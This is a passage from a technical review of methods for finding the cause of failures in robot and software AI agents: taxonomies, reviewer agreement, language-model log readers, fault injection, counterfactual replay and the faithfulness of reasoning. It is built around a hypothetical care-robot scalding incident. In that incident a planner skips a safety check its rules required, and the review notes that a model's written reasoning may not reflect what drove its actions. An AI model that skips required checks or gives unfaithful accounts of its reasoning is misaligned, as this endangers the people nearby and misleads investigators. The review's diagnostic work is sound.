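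Wang and colleagues then used the labels to choose four additions to the system, leaving the action model unchanged. They gave the planner instructions drawn from demonstration videos, which raised success from 19% to 25%, and a searchable memory of earlier images, which raised it to 29%. Checking the distance to the target, and correcting the robot's position if needed, raised it to 40%. Correcting the gripper's position raised it to 47%. In kitchens with new layouts, the complete system succeeded in 49% of runs, compared with 18% for the original. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 5 to 13 in 20 trials.

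These fixes also test the labels, because if the labels are accurate, a fix aimed at one category should mostly help runs from that category. The position correction turned 15 failures into successes. Reviewers had labelled 11 of these as navigation failures, 4 as manipulation and none as planning. The gripper correction turned 10 failures into successes, 9 of which had been labelled manipulation. This is better evidence for the labels than agreement among reviewers would be, although only the position correction, of the four fixes, had a statistically clear separate effect.

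### What the categories leave out

The scheme has no category for perception. Wang and colleagues count errors in locating a target as manipulation failures, so the 53.1% includes runs in which the arm may have moved accurately to the wrong place. A reviewer who applied the scheme to the jug incident would have to classify the false report that the jug was empty as a planning or manipulation failure.

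The categories also group failures by stage of the task rather than by layer of the robot. One action model both drove the robot and moved its arm, so 64 of the 81 failures, those in navigation and manipulation, arose while that model was controlling the robot. The largest single gain came from checking the robot's distance from the target before the arm began to move, although a manufacturer might conclude from the failure counts that it should retrain the action model.

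The reviewers had help that an accident investigator may lack. They had the simulator's record of where objects were, and they checked labels that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had proposed after examining each failed run three times. People may be more likely to accept a suggested answer than to reach it on their own.

### How other studies divide up failures

In *CLARO* (Kim, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), a planner directs an arm that retrieves a named object from a cluttered table. The researchers reviewed every failure in 100 simulated runs and set aside those that came from locating or grasping an object, which left ten planner failures. In five, the planner never identified the target. In three, it identified the target but wasted moves, for instance by pushing aside objects that were not in the way. In the other two, it kept repeating an action that achieved nothing.

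For the failed runs on a real arm, Kim and colleagues counted every step that contributed to a failure, without choosing a root cause. They found 51 such steps:

- 22 (43.1%) were failures to find or carry out a grasp.
- 19 (37.3%) were pushes that failed or made the clutter worse.
- 10 (19.6%) came from a poor outline of the object in the camera image.

These categories overlap because one fault can lead to another. Kim and colleagues note that an incomplete outline can make the arm grasp the wrong part of an object and collide with something. The planner also chooses which object to push and in which direction, so a harmful push may be a planner fault even though the list has no planner category.

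In another study, almost all the failures were errors of interpretation. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns household instructions into formal goals and passes them to a conventional planning program. The system failed 17 of 150 tasks. In 13 of them, it linked a phrase to the wrong object or place, as when it took "the study" to mean a bedroom instead of the home office. In two others it left out part of the goal, in one it left out an instruction to avoid a corridor, and in one it produced no valid goal.

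Nam and colleagues could find these errors by comparing the system's written goals with goals they had written in advance, which leaves less to a reviewer's judgement. But they gave the system a complete and correct description of each building and checked its plans in software, without moving a robot. Failures such as a camera misreading a jug or a gripper dropping one could not occur, so we can't infer anything about a real robot from their absence.

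Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VLAN*, tried to separate perception from action by recording both in every run. They tested whether seven models named the obstacle on a route correctly and whether the movements they predicted reached the goal without a collision. For one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were:

| | Movement succeeded | Movement failed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle named correctly | 28.9% | 16.4% |
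| Obstacle named wrongly | 33.2% | 21.4% |

Movements succeeded in 64% of runs where the model named the obstacle correctly (28.9 out of 45.3) and in 61% of runs where it named the obstacle wrongly (33.2 out of 54.6). Correcting the name would therefore probably have prevented few of the failures in the last cell (21.4% of runs), though a reviewer might attribute them to perception because the model named the obstacle wrongly and then failed. The two success rates differ by no more than about seven percentage points for any of the seven models, and one model succeeded more often after a wrong name.

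A model can name a barrier correctly but misjudge how far away it is, which is also an error of perception, so the 16.4% are not all planning faults either. Hu and colleagues describe the four groups as categories of outcome and warn that the groups don't fully separate the causes.

### Why the shares do not carry over to another robot or to harm

The share of failures at each stage can change even when the same robot improves. After the four additions, Wang and colleagues' robot still failed 53 times, 47 of them at manipulation. Manipulation's share of the failures had risen from 53.1% to 88.7%, although the action model and the kitchens were the same. Six runs that had failed at planning and six that had failed at navigation now got further and failed at manipulation. An early failure can therefore hide a fault in a later stage that the robot never reached, and a different robot will have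 different early failures.

A share of failures is also not a share of injuries. The 81 failures were all uncompleted tasks, and a missed grasp that harmed nothing counted as much as a dropped pan would have. Even if we leave out harm done during completed tasks, the share of harm that comes from category i is

sᵢhᵢ / (the sum of s × h over all categories),

where s is a category's share of failures and h is the probability that a failure of that kind injures someone. Suppose that 5% of planning failures cause an injury, because they include carrying hot water past people, compared with 1% of navigation failures and 0.5% of manipulation failures. With Wang and colleagues' shares, planning would account for 21% of the failures but 67% of the injuries. The injury rates here are invented, and none of these studies measured real ones.

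A share could still help an investigator decide where to look first, but it cannot establish what happened in a particular case, for the same reason that a planner's general record cannot.

### Two rules for choosing one error

Wang and colleagues' method amounts to an earliest-error rule, which assigns the failure to the earliest error that the robot never recovered from. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for teams of software agents, which can be called the missed-check rule. If a later component was supposed to catch an error and missed it, this rule assigns the failure to that component, because the system could still have recovered until then. In the paper's example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, so the rule assigns the failure to the verifier.

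The two rules give different answers for the jug incident. The earliest error was perception's report at 1.2 s that the jug was empty. But the planner skipped the check that its rules required below 0.8, so under the missed-check rule the failure belongs to the planner at 2.0 s. Small changes to the incident alter the labels:

| Version of the incident | Earliest-error rule | Missed-check rule |
|---|---|---|
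| As described: "empty" at 0.58, no check | Perception, 1.2 s | Planner, 2.0 s |
| "Empty" at 0.90, so no check is due | Perception, 1.2 s | Perception, 1.2 s |
| "Empty" at 0.58; the planner orders a check, which wrongly confirms it | Perception, 1.2 s | The layer that carried out the check |
| "Full" at 0.95; the planner orders the same journey | Planner, 2.0 s | Planner, 2.0 s |

The missed-check rule is closer to the legal idea of duty and breach, since it depends on who was supposed to catch the error. It also avoids a problem with the earliest-error rule, which can attribute the failure to a perception system whose scores were properly calibrated. But it can draw attention away from a component that keeps producing errors for others to catch. A manufacturer that repaired only the planner's checking would still have a robot that often misreads jugs. Recording both labels takes little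 effort, and a difference between them shows that a safeguard existed and did not work.

Chen and colleagues also formally define the decisive step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation ends in failure. This definition can conflict with their rule about missed checks. For more than seven seconds after the planner's order at 2.0 s, the planner could still have ordered a check, or a person could have pressed the stop button. Taken literally, the definition would move the decisive step to the slip at 9.4 s or later. To apply it, an investigator first has to decide which interventions were realistic.

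Neither rule can reach an error made before the log begins, such as the choice of the 15 N force limit.

### How far reviewers agree

Wang and colleagues had three reviewers independently sort 30 of the failures into the three categories, and the reviewers were unanimous on 26. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, corrects for that:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

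where P is the proportion of pairs of reviewers who agree and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two of the three reviewers agreed in each of the four disputed cases, P is 0.91. Half the cases were manipulation failures and about a quarter fell into each of the other categories, so Pₑ is about 0.38. That gives κ = 0.86, the value that Wang and colleagues report.

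Agreement falls as the question becomes more precise. When the reviewers had to choose among 11 detailed categories, they were unanimous on 24 of 30 cases and κ was 0.79. Chen and colleagues' annotators reached 0.72 on a similar measure when naming the responsible component of a software system, and 0.64 when naming the decisive step.

Reviewers may sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three screened experts read 289 logs of software agents. For every step, each expert noted whether it contributed to the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead. Their choices differed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of a correct run. For example, one expert expected an agent to begin by searching the web, while another accepted one that started by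 writing code, so they placed the first mistake at different steps.

Therefore, In and colleagues keep all the answers and rank the steps by the proportion of experts who marked them. For the jug incident, three reviewers might all mark the missing check, two might mark the misreport and one the weak grip, which gives 100%, 67% and 33%. This format suits an incident with several but-for causes better than a single label. The percentages measure agreement among reviewers, not the probability that a step was a cause. The one reviewer who marked the grip would still be right that a firmer grip would have prevented the scald.

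Reviewers may also judge a decision more harshly when they know how it turned out. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by showing eight people the arm's earlier actions, its current action and the planner's stated reason, but not the result. In 300 judgements, they rated 85.3% of the actions as helpful, 10.0% as neutral and 4.7% as harmful. An investigator could do the same with the jug incident by giving reviewers only what the planner had received by 2.0 s. A reviewer who also had the checking rule would probably still notice the missing check, but one without it might find the order reasonable, which would suggest that the planner can be faulted under the rule but not by common sense.

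### Language models that examine video and sensor records

Reading logs takes a long time, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song presented REFLECT, an early system for robots, in 2023. It converted camera images, sound and the robot's own readings into a written summary, and a language model then used the summary to find and explain the failure. The language model could not find details that the summary had left out. Pacaud and colleagues' *Guardian* uses a model that examines images directly.

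An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of how much images reveal without accompanying text. Their planner normally keeps a history of past images together with written results, such as whether a grasp succeeded. They removed parts of that history and measured success in the more cluttered simulated scenes:

| History kept by the planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Images and text | 88.6% |
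| Text only | 80.4% |
| Images only | 61.7% |
| None | 52.9% |

With images alone, the planner could not reliably tell a successful grasp from a failed attempt that had left the scene unchanged. The experiment tested a planner during a task, whereas a person investigating a failure can study a video for longer. Still, it suggests that an accurate record of what each action achieved is more useful than additional footage.

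### Language models that read text logs

Most measurements of how well language models investigate failures come from software agents, whose logs are text. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with one responsible agent and one decisive step. According to Chen and colleagues, language models named the right agent in 51.1 to 54.3% of the runs and the right step in 12.5 to 13.5%. The logs contain each agent's output but not its input. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log.

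Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, supplies the missing information for 220 failures of three systems that do research, everyday web tasks and programming. Each log contains the full input to every step. It also comes with metadata, meaning the task, the components' instructions and tools, and the design of the system. The best method that worked from the log alone let a language model search through it and look up entries as needed. It named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record:

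| Record | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter because the planner can give the same order in response to different messages. In the jug incident, even a more capable reader could not tell from a log of outputs alone whether the planner had received the score of 0.58 or only the word "empty".

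How a model reads the log also affects its accuracy. Models found the right step in 28.1% of cases when given the whole log at once, 16.7% when they read it one step at a time, and 12.9% when they repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. With the halving method, a wrong choice early on excludes the right step from the rest of the search.

The figures of 65.9% and 30.3% also depend on giving the model the correct answer to the task the agents had failed. Without it, they fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. After a robot accident, investigators know that someone was hurt, but they may not agree on what the robot should have done. But current models would probably score higher than those in these tests, which include GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

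Errors early in a run are the hardest to find. Chen and colleagues divided the failures of one of the systems, Magentic-One, into thirds by when the decisive step came. Accuracy was 8% for the earliest third, 19% for the middle and 52% for the latest. They suggest that a bad plan at the start may leave no visible sign until something fails much later, while the evidence of a late error tends to be close to it.

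If the labelled step is the last one in 80 of a benchmark's 100 logs, a program that always names the last step will score 80% without reading any of them. A high score therefore means little until someone has compared it with the score for always naming the last step, or the first. In the jug incident, the program would name the slip at 9.4 s. That answer is wrong under both the earliest-error rule and the missed-check rule, though it sounds plausible because the slip released the water.

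Scoring language models against a single label has made them look worse than they are, according to In and colleagues, since a model may name a step that some experts would also have chosen. When they asked models the same question several times, the varied answers matched the views of different experts. A benchmark that accepts several answers must also penalise wrong ones, or a model could score well by naming many steps. An investigator can also question a model repeatedly and use the different answers as a list of possibilities to test.

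These scores may not apply to robots. Chen and colleagues assume that exactly one component acts at each step. In a robot, several layers work at once and at very different rates, so someone has to decide what counts as a step before a model can identify one. The benchmarks also contain only failures that some component caused, but a robot accident may not be the fault of any layer. Du and Chen's language-model judges blamed one even in such cases.

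A language model's answer is therefore most useful as a suspicion to check. Chen and colleagues tried a simple check in which the model proposed steps that were likely to be at fault, then reran the system from those points to work out what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Accuracy in identifying the step at fault rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and accuracy in identifying the component rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

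## Experiments that change one layer and run the task again

A log records one run, so it doesn't show what would have happened if one layer had behaved differently. When a slip follows a false report, the report may have caused the slip, or something else may have caused both. For example, steam from the jug might have fogged the camera and wetted the gripper's fingers. An experiment can rule out a shared cause because the investigator changes one layer and keeps everything else the same. If the outcome then changes more often than chance would explain, the change to that layer affected the outcome.

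Researchers run these experiments in two ways. In fault injection, they put a known fault into one layer and observe what happens, usually before anyone has been hurt. In counterfactual replay, they take a run that has already gone wrong, change one step, and run the task again. Fault injection shows how a kind of fault generally affects a robot. An investigator needs replay to find the cause of a particular injury, though earlier fault injection can suggest which replays to try first.

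### Putting a known fault into one layer

In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) had a simulated arm pick up a red block and put it in a marked zone. The language model Llama-3 planned the movements in 75 runs, and a short scripted program planned them in another 75. Each Llama-3 run was paired with a scripted run that had the same starting positions, the same fault and the same random seed, a number that fixes the simulator's chance events.

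| Fault | Language-model planner | Scripted planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 succeeded | 10 of 10 |
| Planner receives an old view of the scene | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Grip may fail as the arm lifts | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Target positions shifted out of reach | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Old view and weak grip together | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Text of the plan corrupted | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

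Excluding the last row, each planner succeeded in 33 of 60 runs (55.0%). Ten of those 60 runs had no fault, and without them the figure is 23 of 50. The two planners succeeded and failed in the same runs. The seed decided whether the block slipped, so when the grip failed, it failed for both. The scripted planner's runs show that a different planner would have dropped the block too. Without those runs, an investigator might have suspected the language model's plans.

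The set-up explains the contrast between 0% and 100% in the last row. The language model wrote its plan in JSON, a structured text format, and the fault deleted or garbled parts of that text. The scripted planner passed its plan on inside the program without writing it as JSON, so the fault could not affect it. Joy therefore treats the result as a test of the interface, not of the model's reasoning. The interface failed safely, because a checking program rejected every damaged plan and the arm stayed still.

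An injected fault may also differ from the one the researcher intended. Joy requested delays of 0.56 to 1.5 seconds in the view of the scene, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history when the planner read the scene, so every delay was actually 0.5 seconds. In that time the block settled 2.5 cm, within the gripper's tolerance of about 3.5 cm. The perfect score therefore shows that the arm coped with one small delay and a nearly motionless block, which is an easier test than a resident reaching for a cup.

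Planners with equal success rates can differ in safety. With targets out of reach, both planners failed every time, but the safety monitor recorded violations at all three strengths of the fault with the language model and only at the strongest with the scripted planner. The experiment covers one task, one small model and five runs at each strength. Those five runs can be duplicates, because the model always chose its most probable output. Repeats of the out-of-reach fault left the block in exactly the same place.

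*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) used many more repeats. For each faulty run, it flipped two bits in one of the language model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and left the tools and surroundings unchanged. It ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one. The fault-free runs are necessary because a language model sometimes fails even when nothing is wrong with its hardware.

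### Restoring a run and changing one step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, sets out a replay method for software agents:

1. Record everything the model received before each decision, the action it chose, the result that came back, and a score for the final outcome.
2. Choose a step and restore the exact state before it, keeping the earlier steps as they happened.
3. Make one change at that step.
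4. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times, because the model may choose differently each time.
5. Work out how often the bad outcome occurs, compare that with the original run, and give a confidence interval for the difference.

The method allows five kinds of change, which would look like this in the jug incident:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Redraw a decision | Give the planner the same message again and let it choose afresh |
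| Force an action | Make the planner order a check |
| Replace a result | Have perception report the jug as full |
| Edit the history | Remove an earlier message from what the planner receives |
| Swap the model | Let another planner take over from that step |

Redrawing an early decision can make it look like a cause when it isn't, because the later decisions are redrawn too. Suppose the planner's first order had been to carry away a spoon. If an investigator redraws that order, the planner also decides again about the jug, and this time it may order the check. The spoon order would then look like a cause of the scald. Shah therefore places the cause at the latest step where redrawing still reliably changes the outcome. After that step, the run is bound to fail. In the jug incident, this step would probably be the planner's order at 2.0 s. Like the missed-check rule, the method tends to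 place the cause at the last chance to prevent the harm. It would reveal perception's error only if the investigator replaced the report itself.

Changing one step at a time also counts some effects twice. If a failure needs two errors, correcting either prevents it, so each seems to account for the whole failure. Shah divides the effect using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each step adds over all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial case of this kind, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps with errors and almost nothing to an irrelevant third step. The total was 0.909, close to the correct 0.91. In the jug incident, where the scald required all three faults, the method would assign one third to each, although each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

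Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers and excluded tools that have real side effects. A robot arm is such a tool, because restoring a file can't undo a physical action such as spilling water.

### Why a replay needs a placebo

A run that succeeds after a change might have succeeded without it. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) examined 536 failures of software agents that work in teams. Rerunning the task up to three times without guidance fixed 6.90% of them. Methods that first gave the agents feedback on what had gone wrong did no better. A developer who gave such feedback and saw the next run succeed could easily have credited the diagnosis for a success that was due to chance.

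Restoring the run to a late step removes some of this luck. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps all the earlier steps fixed because a full rerun may diverge in ways unrelated to the change under test. The steps after the change still vary, so an investigator also needs a placebo rerun, a replay with nothing changed.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build the placebo into their score. A model reads the record of a failed run, names a step and proposes one replacement action. A program restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. The score is

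gain = (sum of Y(t, a′)) / k − (sum of Y(t, a)) / k,

where t is the step, a the original action, a′ the replacement and k the number of reruns of each kind, which was 5. Y is 1 if a rerun succeeds and 0 if it fails. The second term is the placebo.

In one case, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Several models proposed a better email at step 43. All five reruns then succeeded, compared with one of five placebo reruns, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model proposed a different refund at step 42. None of its reruns succeeded, which on its own would have made the change look useless rather than harmful. But three of the five placebo reruns from that step succeeded, so the change scored −60.

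Thirteen models each diagnosed 62 failures. The best, xAI's Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't reliably rank the models. There were five failures that no model could fix. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, always change the last step, its gain fell from 45.2 points to 28.1. Naming the last step can score well against some sets of labels, but it works less well when someone has to act on the answer.

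They also tested whether models that can explain a failure can prevent one. In this second test, a model watched a run without knowing whether it would fail, and could replace one action before the agent did anything irreversible. Four models took both tests on the same failures. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at explaining failures, but its gain was 14.5 points lower when it had to intervene live. The other three showed no significant difference. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol made the agent read something, often early, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. Even if a model explains accidents well, a manufacturer should therefore test its live interventions separately before using it to supervise a robot.

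A correction can work at a later step than the one where the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading a company policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund would work, and they accept both in their scoring.

All these tasks are simulated office work, such as refunds, product recalls and stock records. The program can restore the state exactly, and it confirms this by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result is identical. The researchers kept only failures that recurred in at least four of five placebo reruns. A robot accident may be much rarer and happen in surroundings that nobody can restore so precisely.

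### Replays of robots and cars

*MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent for a robot. A language-model planner gives a simulated robot orders for tasks such as making coffee and sorting laundry. After a failure, a second language model suggests which order was wrong and what should replace or follow it. The program restores the simulator to its state before that order, makes the change and lets the planner continue. It draws random disturbances, such as failed grasps and missed detections, once and uses the same ones in every version it compares, so that no version does better through luck.

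Only 54.5% of the second model's 3,114 suggestions passed when rerun in the simulator, even though that model had the full rules of each task, which the planner did not. Bernat and colleagues developed the method to produce training data rather than to investigate accidents. A planner trained on untested suggestions recovered from 5.0% of disturbances, compared with 26.3% for one trained only on suggestions that had passed. The method changes only the planner's orders, so it cannot find a fault in the gripper's settings.

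An earlier system for driverless cars changes both the surroundings and the software. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, rebuild an accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and the vehicles around it. In their main example, a car stops dead in a roundabout behind a red truck. The investigation has three stages:

1. The program removes objects from the scene and replays the run. Without the truck, the car drives on, so the truck triggered the stop.
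2. It compares the messages between software modules in the two runs and finds the first module whose output differs.
3. It puts the truck back and varies that module's settings. The car braked whenever a model put the probability of needing to brake above 0.1, and the truck had raised this to about 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5 the car didn't stop. Raising its maximum speed made no difference.

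The second stage saves a lot of time, because one widely used driving system has more than 1,100 settings. Feng and colleagues applied the method to 144 accidents of 12 types. But even if changing a setting would have prevented an accident, the original setting was not necessarily wrong, since a car with a threshold of 0.5 might also drive through some real red lights.

The second stage could also mislead someone investigating the jug incident. Suppose the investigator replaces the jug of hot water with an empty one. The perception layer outputs "empty" in both runs, perhaps with a different score, and the planner issues the same command. The first clear difference appears at the gripper, which now holds the jug. A search for the first difference can miss faults like the one in perception, where the output stayed the same when the jug's contents changed.

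Some failures would have happened whatever the robot chose to do. *WhatIf* (2026) estimates physical properties such as mass and friction from the failed run, then searches for the action that would have done best under them. Its measure, regret, is the expected improvement of that action over the one the robot took. The choice of action was at fault if regret is above zero, while zero means no available action would have helped. The result therefore depends on which actions the investigator counts as available. Regret may be zero if they include only ways of lifting the full jug with at most 15 N of force, but it is positive if they also include leaving the jug on the table.

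### Telling perception, grasping and movement apart

Perception can fail for many reasons, and several may produce the same wrong label. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, treat each possible fault as a change to the system and predict what it would do to a set of checks, such as image sharpness and the number of recognisable points in view. They then compare the predictions with the actual results and update the probability of each fault by Bayes' rule:

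new probability of fault i = wᵢpᵢ / (the sum of w × p over all faults),

where w is a fault's probability before the check and p is the probability of the observed result if that fault were present. Suppose a damaged lens and poor light are equally likely, and a check gives a result that has a probability of 0.8 with a damaged lens and 0.2 in poor light. The probability of a damaged lens then rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

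The test used a simulated spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid by camera. Every method compared identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only one identified the mild faults, by turning the spacecraft to get more informative images. An investigator of the jug incident could likewise move the same camera around a similar jug. The method assumes that perception has only one fault at a time, so it could fail if the lens is dirty and the light is poor.

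Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, distinguish failures caused by a bad grasp from those caused by the movement after it, which they call planning. They first set aside grasps on the wrong part of an object. For the rest, they keep the grasp the same and repeat the task with small variations. If at least 80% of the repeats succeed, the grasp is evidently good enough, and they attribute any failure to the movement. If at most 20% succeed and the object slips or drops, they attribute failures to the grasp. They discard cases in between or give them less definite labels. A model trained on these labels then estimates how likely each cause is from a single failed run.

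The model reproduces the labels almost perfectly, but Xu and colleagues say the labels are "not intended as ground-truth causal annotations". The high score shows that the model learned their rule, but not that the rule finds the true cause. Some indirect evidence suggests that the labels are useful. In one simulated set-up, training both parts without attribution lowered the average success rate by 6.0 points, while the complete method raised it by 31.5 points. For the jug incident, the rule would probably label the grasp as the cause, since a full jug would keep slipping at 15 N. The rule has no category for an order that the planner should never have given.

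### What a replay demands of a robot

Replay needs a simulator that matches the scene in the ways that affect the outcome. For the jug incident, these include the amount of water, the friction between fingers and jug, and the resident's position. If the simulated friction coefficient were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the gripper could hold 21 N instead of 15 N, and the jug might never slip. An investigator can test the simulator by running the original sequence unchanged. If the scald hardly ever occurs, either the simulator is wrong or the accident was rare, and the investigator can't tell which from the reruns alone. Running the task with the real jug, filled with cold water, and a dummy in the resident's place would help show which explanation is right.

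Learned simulators, which predict what a camera would see next, tend to predict success for actions that fail. This bias could make almost any proposed correction look effective, so their results need particular caution. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) compared the values that such models gave to successful and failing runs. The gap was only 0.014 when the models were trained on a robot's ordinary failures, and 0.124 when they were trained on failures from replays that changed a recorded run partway through.

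The software must also be the same version that ran on the day. Canale and Soulis note that models served over the internet change over time, but a developer can keep a fixed copy of a model whose weights are public. Joy recorded the model file's digest, a value that changes if anything in the file changes. An investigator who reruns the task with a later version of the planner learns how that version behaves, which may be of little use if the manufacturer has already corrected the fault.

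Even the same version of a model may answer the same message differently. Language models usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely word. But computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and on a shared server that order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed repeated its answers exactly. For hosted models, the method includes reporting how often a replay reproduces the original action.

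An investigator who can repeat a run exactly still needs to vary it. Ten identical runs show what happens with one seed, but not whether the result holds when the jug's position or the planner's wording changes slightly.

The number of reruns needed depends on how common the harm is. If the scald occurred in 10% of placebo reruns and a correction cut this to 1%, an investigator would need about 100 reruns of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A simulator can do that overnight, but a physical arm and jug would take much longer.

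If the log contains the exact message that the planner received at 2.0 s, an investigator can send it again 100 times and count how often the planner orders the check. This test needs the right version of the planner but no simulator or arm. It shows whether the planner usually or only occasionally omits the check when given that message, but not whether the check would have prevented the scald. If replay is impossible, investigators have to rely on the recording, as *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) does for the software of driverless heavy vehicles. This gives them a ranked list of suspected causes to investigate.

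### Replaying the jug incident

Suppose an investigator has a good simulator and the original software, and restores the run to its state just before the perception layer's report at 1.2 s. The rates below are invented.

| Change | Scalds in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 9 |
| Perception reports "full" instead of "empty", still at 0.58 | 1 |
| Perception still reports "empty", but at 0.90 | 9 |
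| The planner orders the check | 1 |
| The force limit is 25 N | 2 |

Correcting the label cut the scalds from 9 in 10 runs to 1 in 10. If the label made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 900 such experiments. The estimated effect is 80 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37 to 92. With only five runs of each kind, a result of 4 scalds against 1 would be much weaker evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time.

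The investigator can also estimate the chance that a correct label would have prevented the actual scald. Of the nine placebo runs that ended in a scald, at most one would still have done so with the correct label. If the ten runs are typical, that chance is at least 8 in 9, or about 89%.

This would be good evidence that the misreport was a cause, but the check and the force limit have effects of similar size, so it was not the only one. The replays also can't show whether any layer breached a duty, because correcting an honest mistake prevents as many scalds as correcting a careless one.

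In the third row, the planner's rules required a check at a score of 0.58 but not at 0.90, yet the scald was equally common at both. The score therefore seems to have had little influence on the planner, although ten runs could miss a modest effect. Improving the calibration of perception's scores would probably prevent few scalds until the planner also began to use them. The replay could isolate the score's effect because the investigator changed nothing else. If the investigator had also corrected the label, the scalds would have fallen, and nobody could have said which change was responsible.

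Like the but-for test, replays that change one thing at a time can miss both causes when either alone is enough to produce the harm. With two such orders to speed up, removing only one would leave the scalds at 9 in 10. The investigator would have to remove both to see the rate change.

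## What the models' written reasoning and internal activity can show

Replays can show that the planner's order at 2.0 s helped cause the scald, but not why the planner gave it. The planner may have treated "be quick" as permission to skip the check. It may have treated the jug as certainly empty, despite the score of 0.58. Or it may have allowed for hot water in the jug but given too little weight to the risk of scalding someone. The log would contain the same order in each case.

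The planner's rules required a check, so its reason for skipping one doesn't affect whether it breached its duty, but it does affect the repair. If "be quick" overrode the checking rule, the manufacturer could reword the rule. If the planner didn't use the score, ordinary software could apply the threshold instead. If the planner underrates burns, it may need retraining, since it would probably make similar mistakes with hot pans.

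### Which questions need a look inside a model

Investigators can often test such explanations from outside by changing the message the planner received and counting how often it then orders the check.

| Possible explanation | Change to the message |
|---|---|
| "Be quick" overrode the checking rule | Remove "and be quick" |
| The planner treated "empty" as certain | State that the jug may be full |
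| The planner gave too little weight to the danger | State that a spill could scald the resident |

If one change makes the planner order the check far more often, that supports the explanation beside it. But a change can address more than one explanation. A warning about scalding also suggests that the jug holds hot water, so it might lead a planner that had treated the jug as empty to order the check.

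*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) used this kind of test on five models that take images. Each request fitted more than one object in a picture, and the models nearly always picked one without asking which the user meant. Marking the objects in the picture hardly helped, and four of the five still handled fewer than 10% of cases correctly. When the researchers also told the models to inspect the picture, judge whether the request was clear and then decide, the same four handled 87 to 91% correctly. The models already had the visual information but lacked a step that linked it to the decision.

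*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) similarly gives a model help from stronger models, with either perception or reasoning, and counts how many of its errors each kind of help corrects. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) checks, among other things, whether a model that answers a question wrongly can answer it once someone names the object in the picture. It warns against treating the resulting labels as the true causes of errors, because an error may have several sources.

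These tests show less about a single action model that outputs only movements. If such a model moves a full glass jug the same way as an empty one, it may not have detected the water, or it may have detected the water but not adjusted the movement. Only its internal activity might show which of these happened.

A model that also produces words is easier to question, but its words may not explain its movements. One of the models Hu and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, named the obstacle correctly but still predicted a failed route in 23.3% of runs.

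### What makes written reasoning faithful

Many planners and some action models write out their reasoning before they act. The planner in the jug incident might have written, "The jug is empty, so I can carry it straight to the sink." An investigator might too readily accept that sentence as the real reason for the robot's action.

Written reasoning is faithful if it describes what determined the model's action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. Written reasoning can help a model act well even if it doesn't describe how the model chose the action.

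The strict test of whether a model acts on its written reasoning is to overwrite part of that reasoning and see whether the action changes to match. If a driving model writes "keep lane" and a researcher replaces this with "turn right", the model is faithful only if it turns right, even though the camera images still suggest going straight.

Foutter and colleagues also define a weaker test that needs only a record of the run. They divide a driving model's reasoning into a description of the scene, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, and check five pairs for consistency:

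- the scene and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

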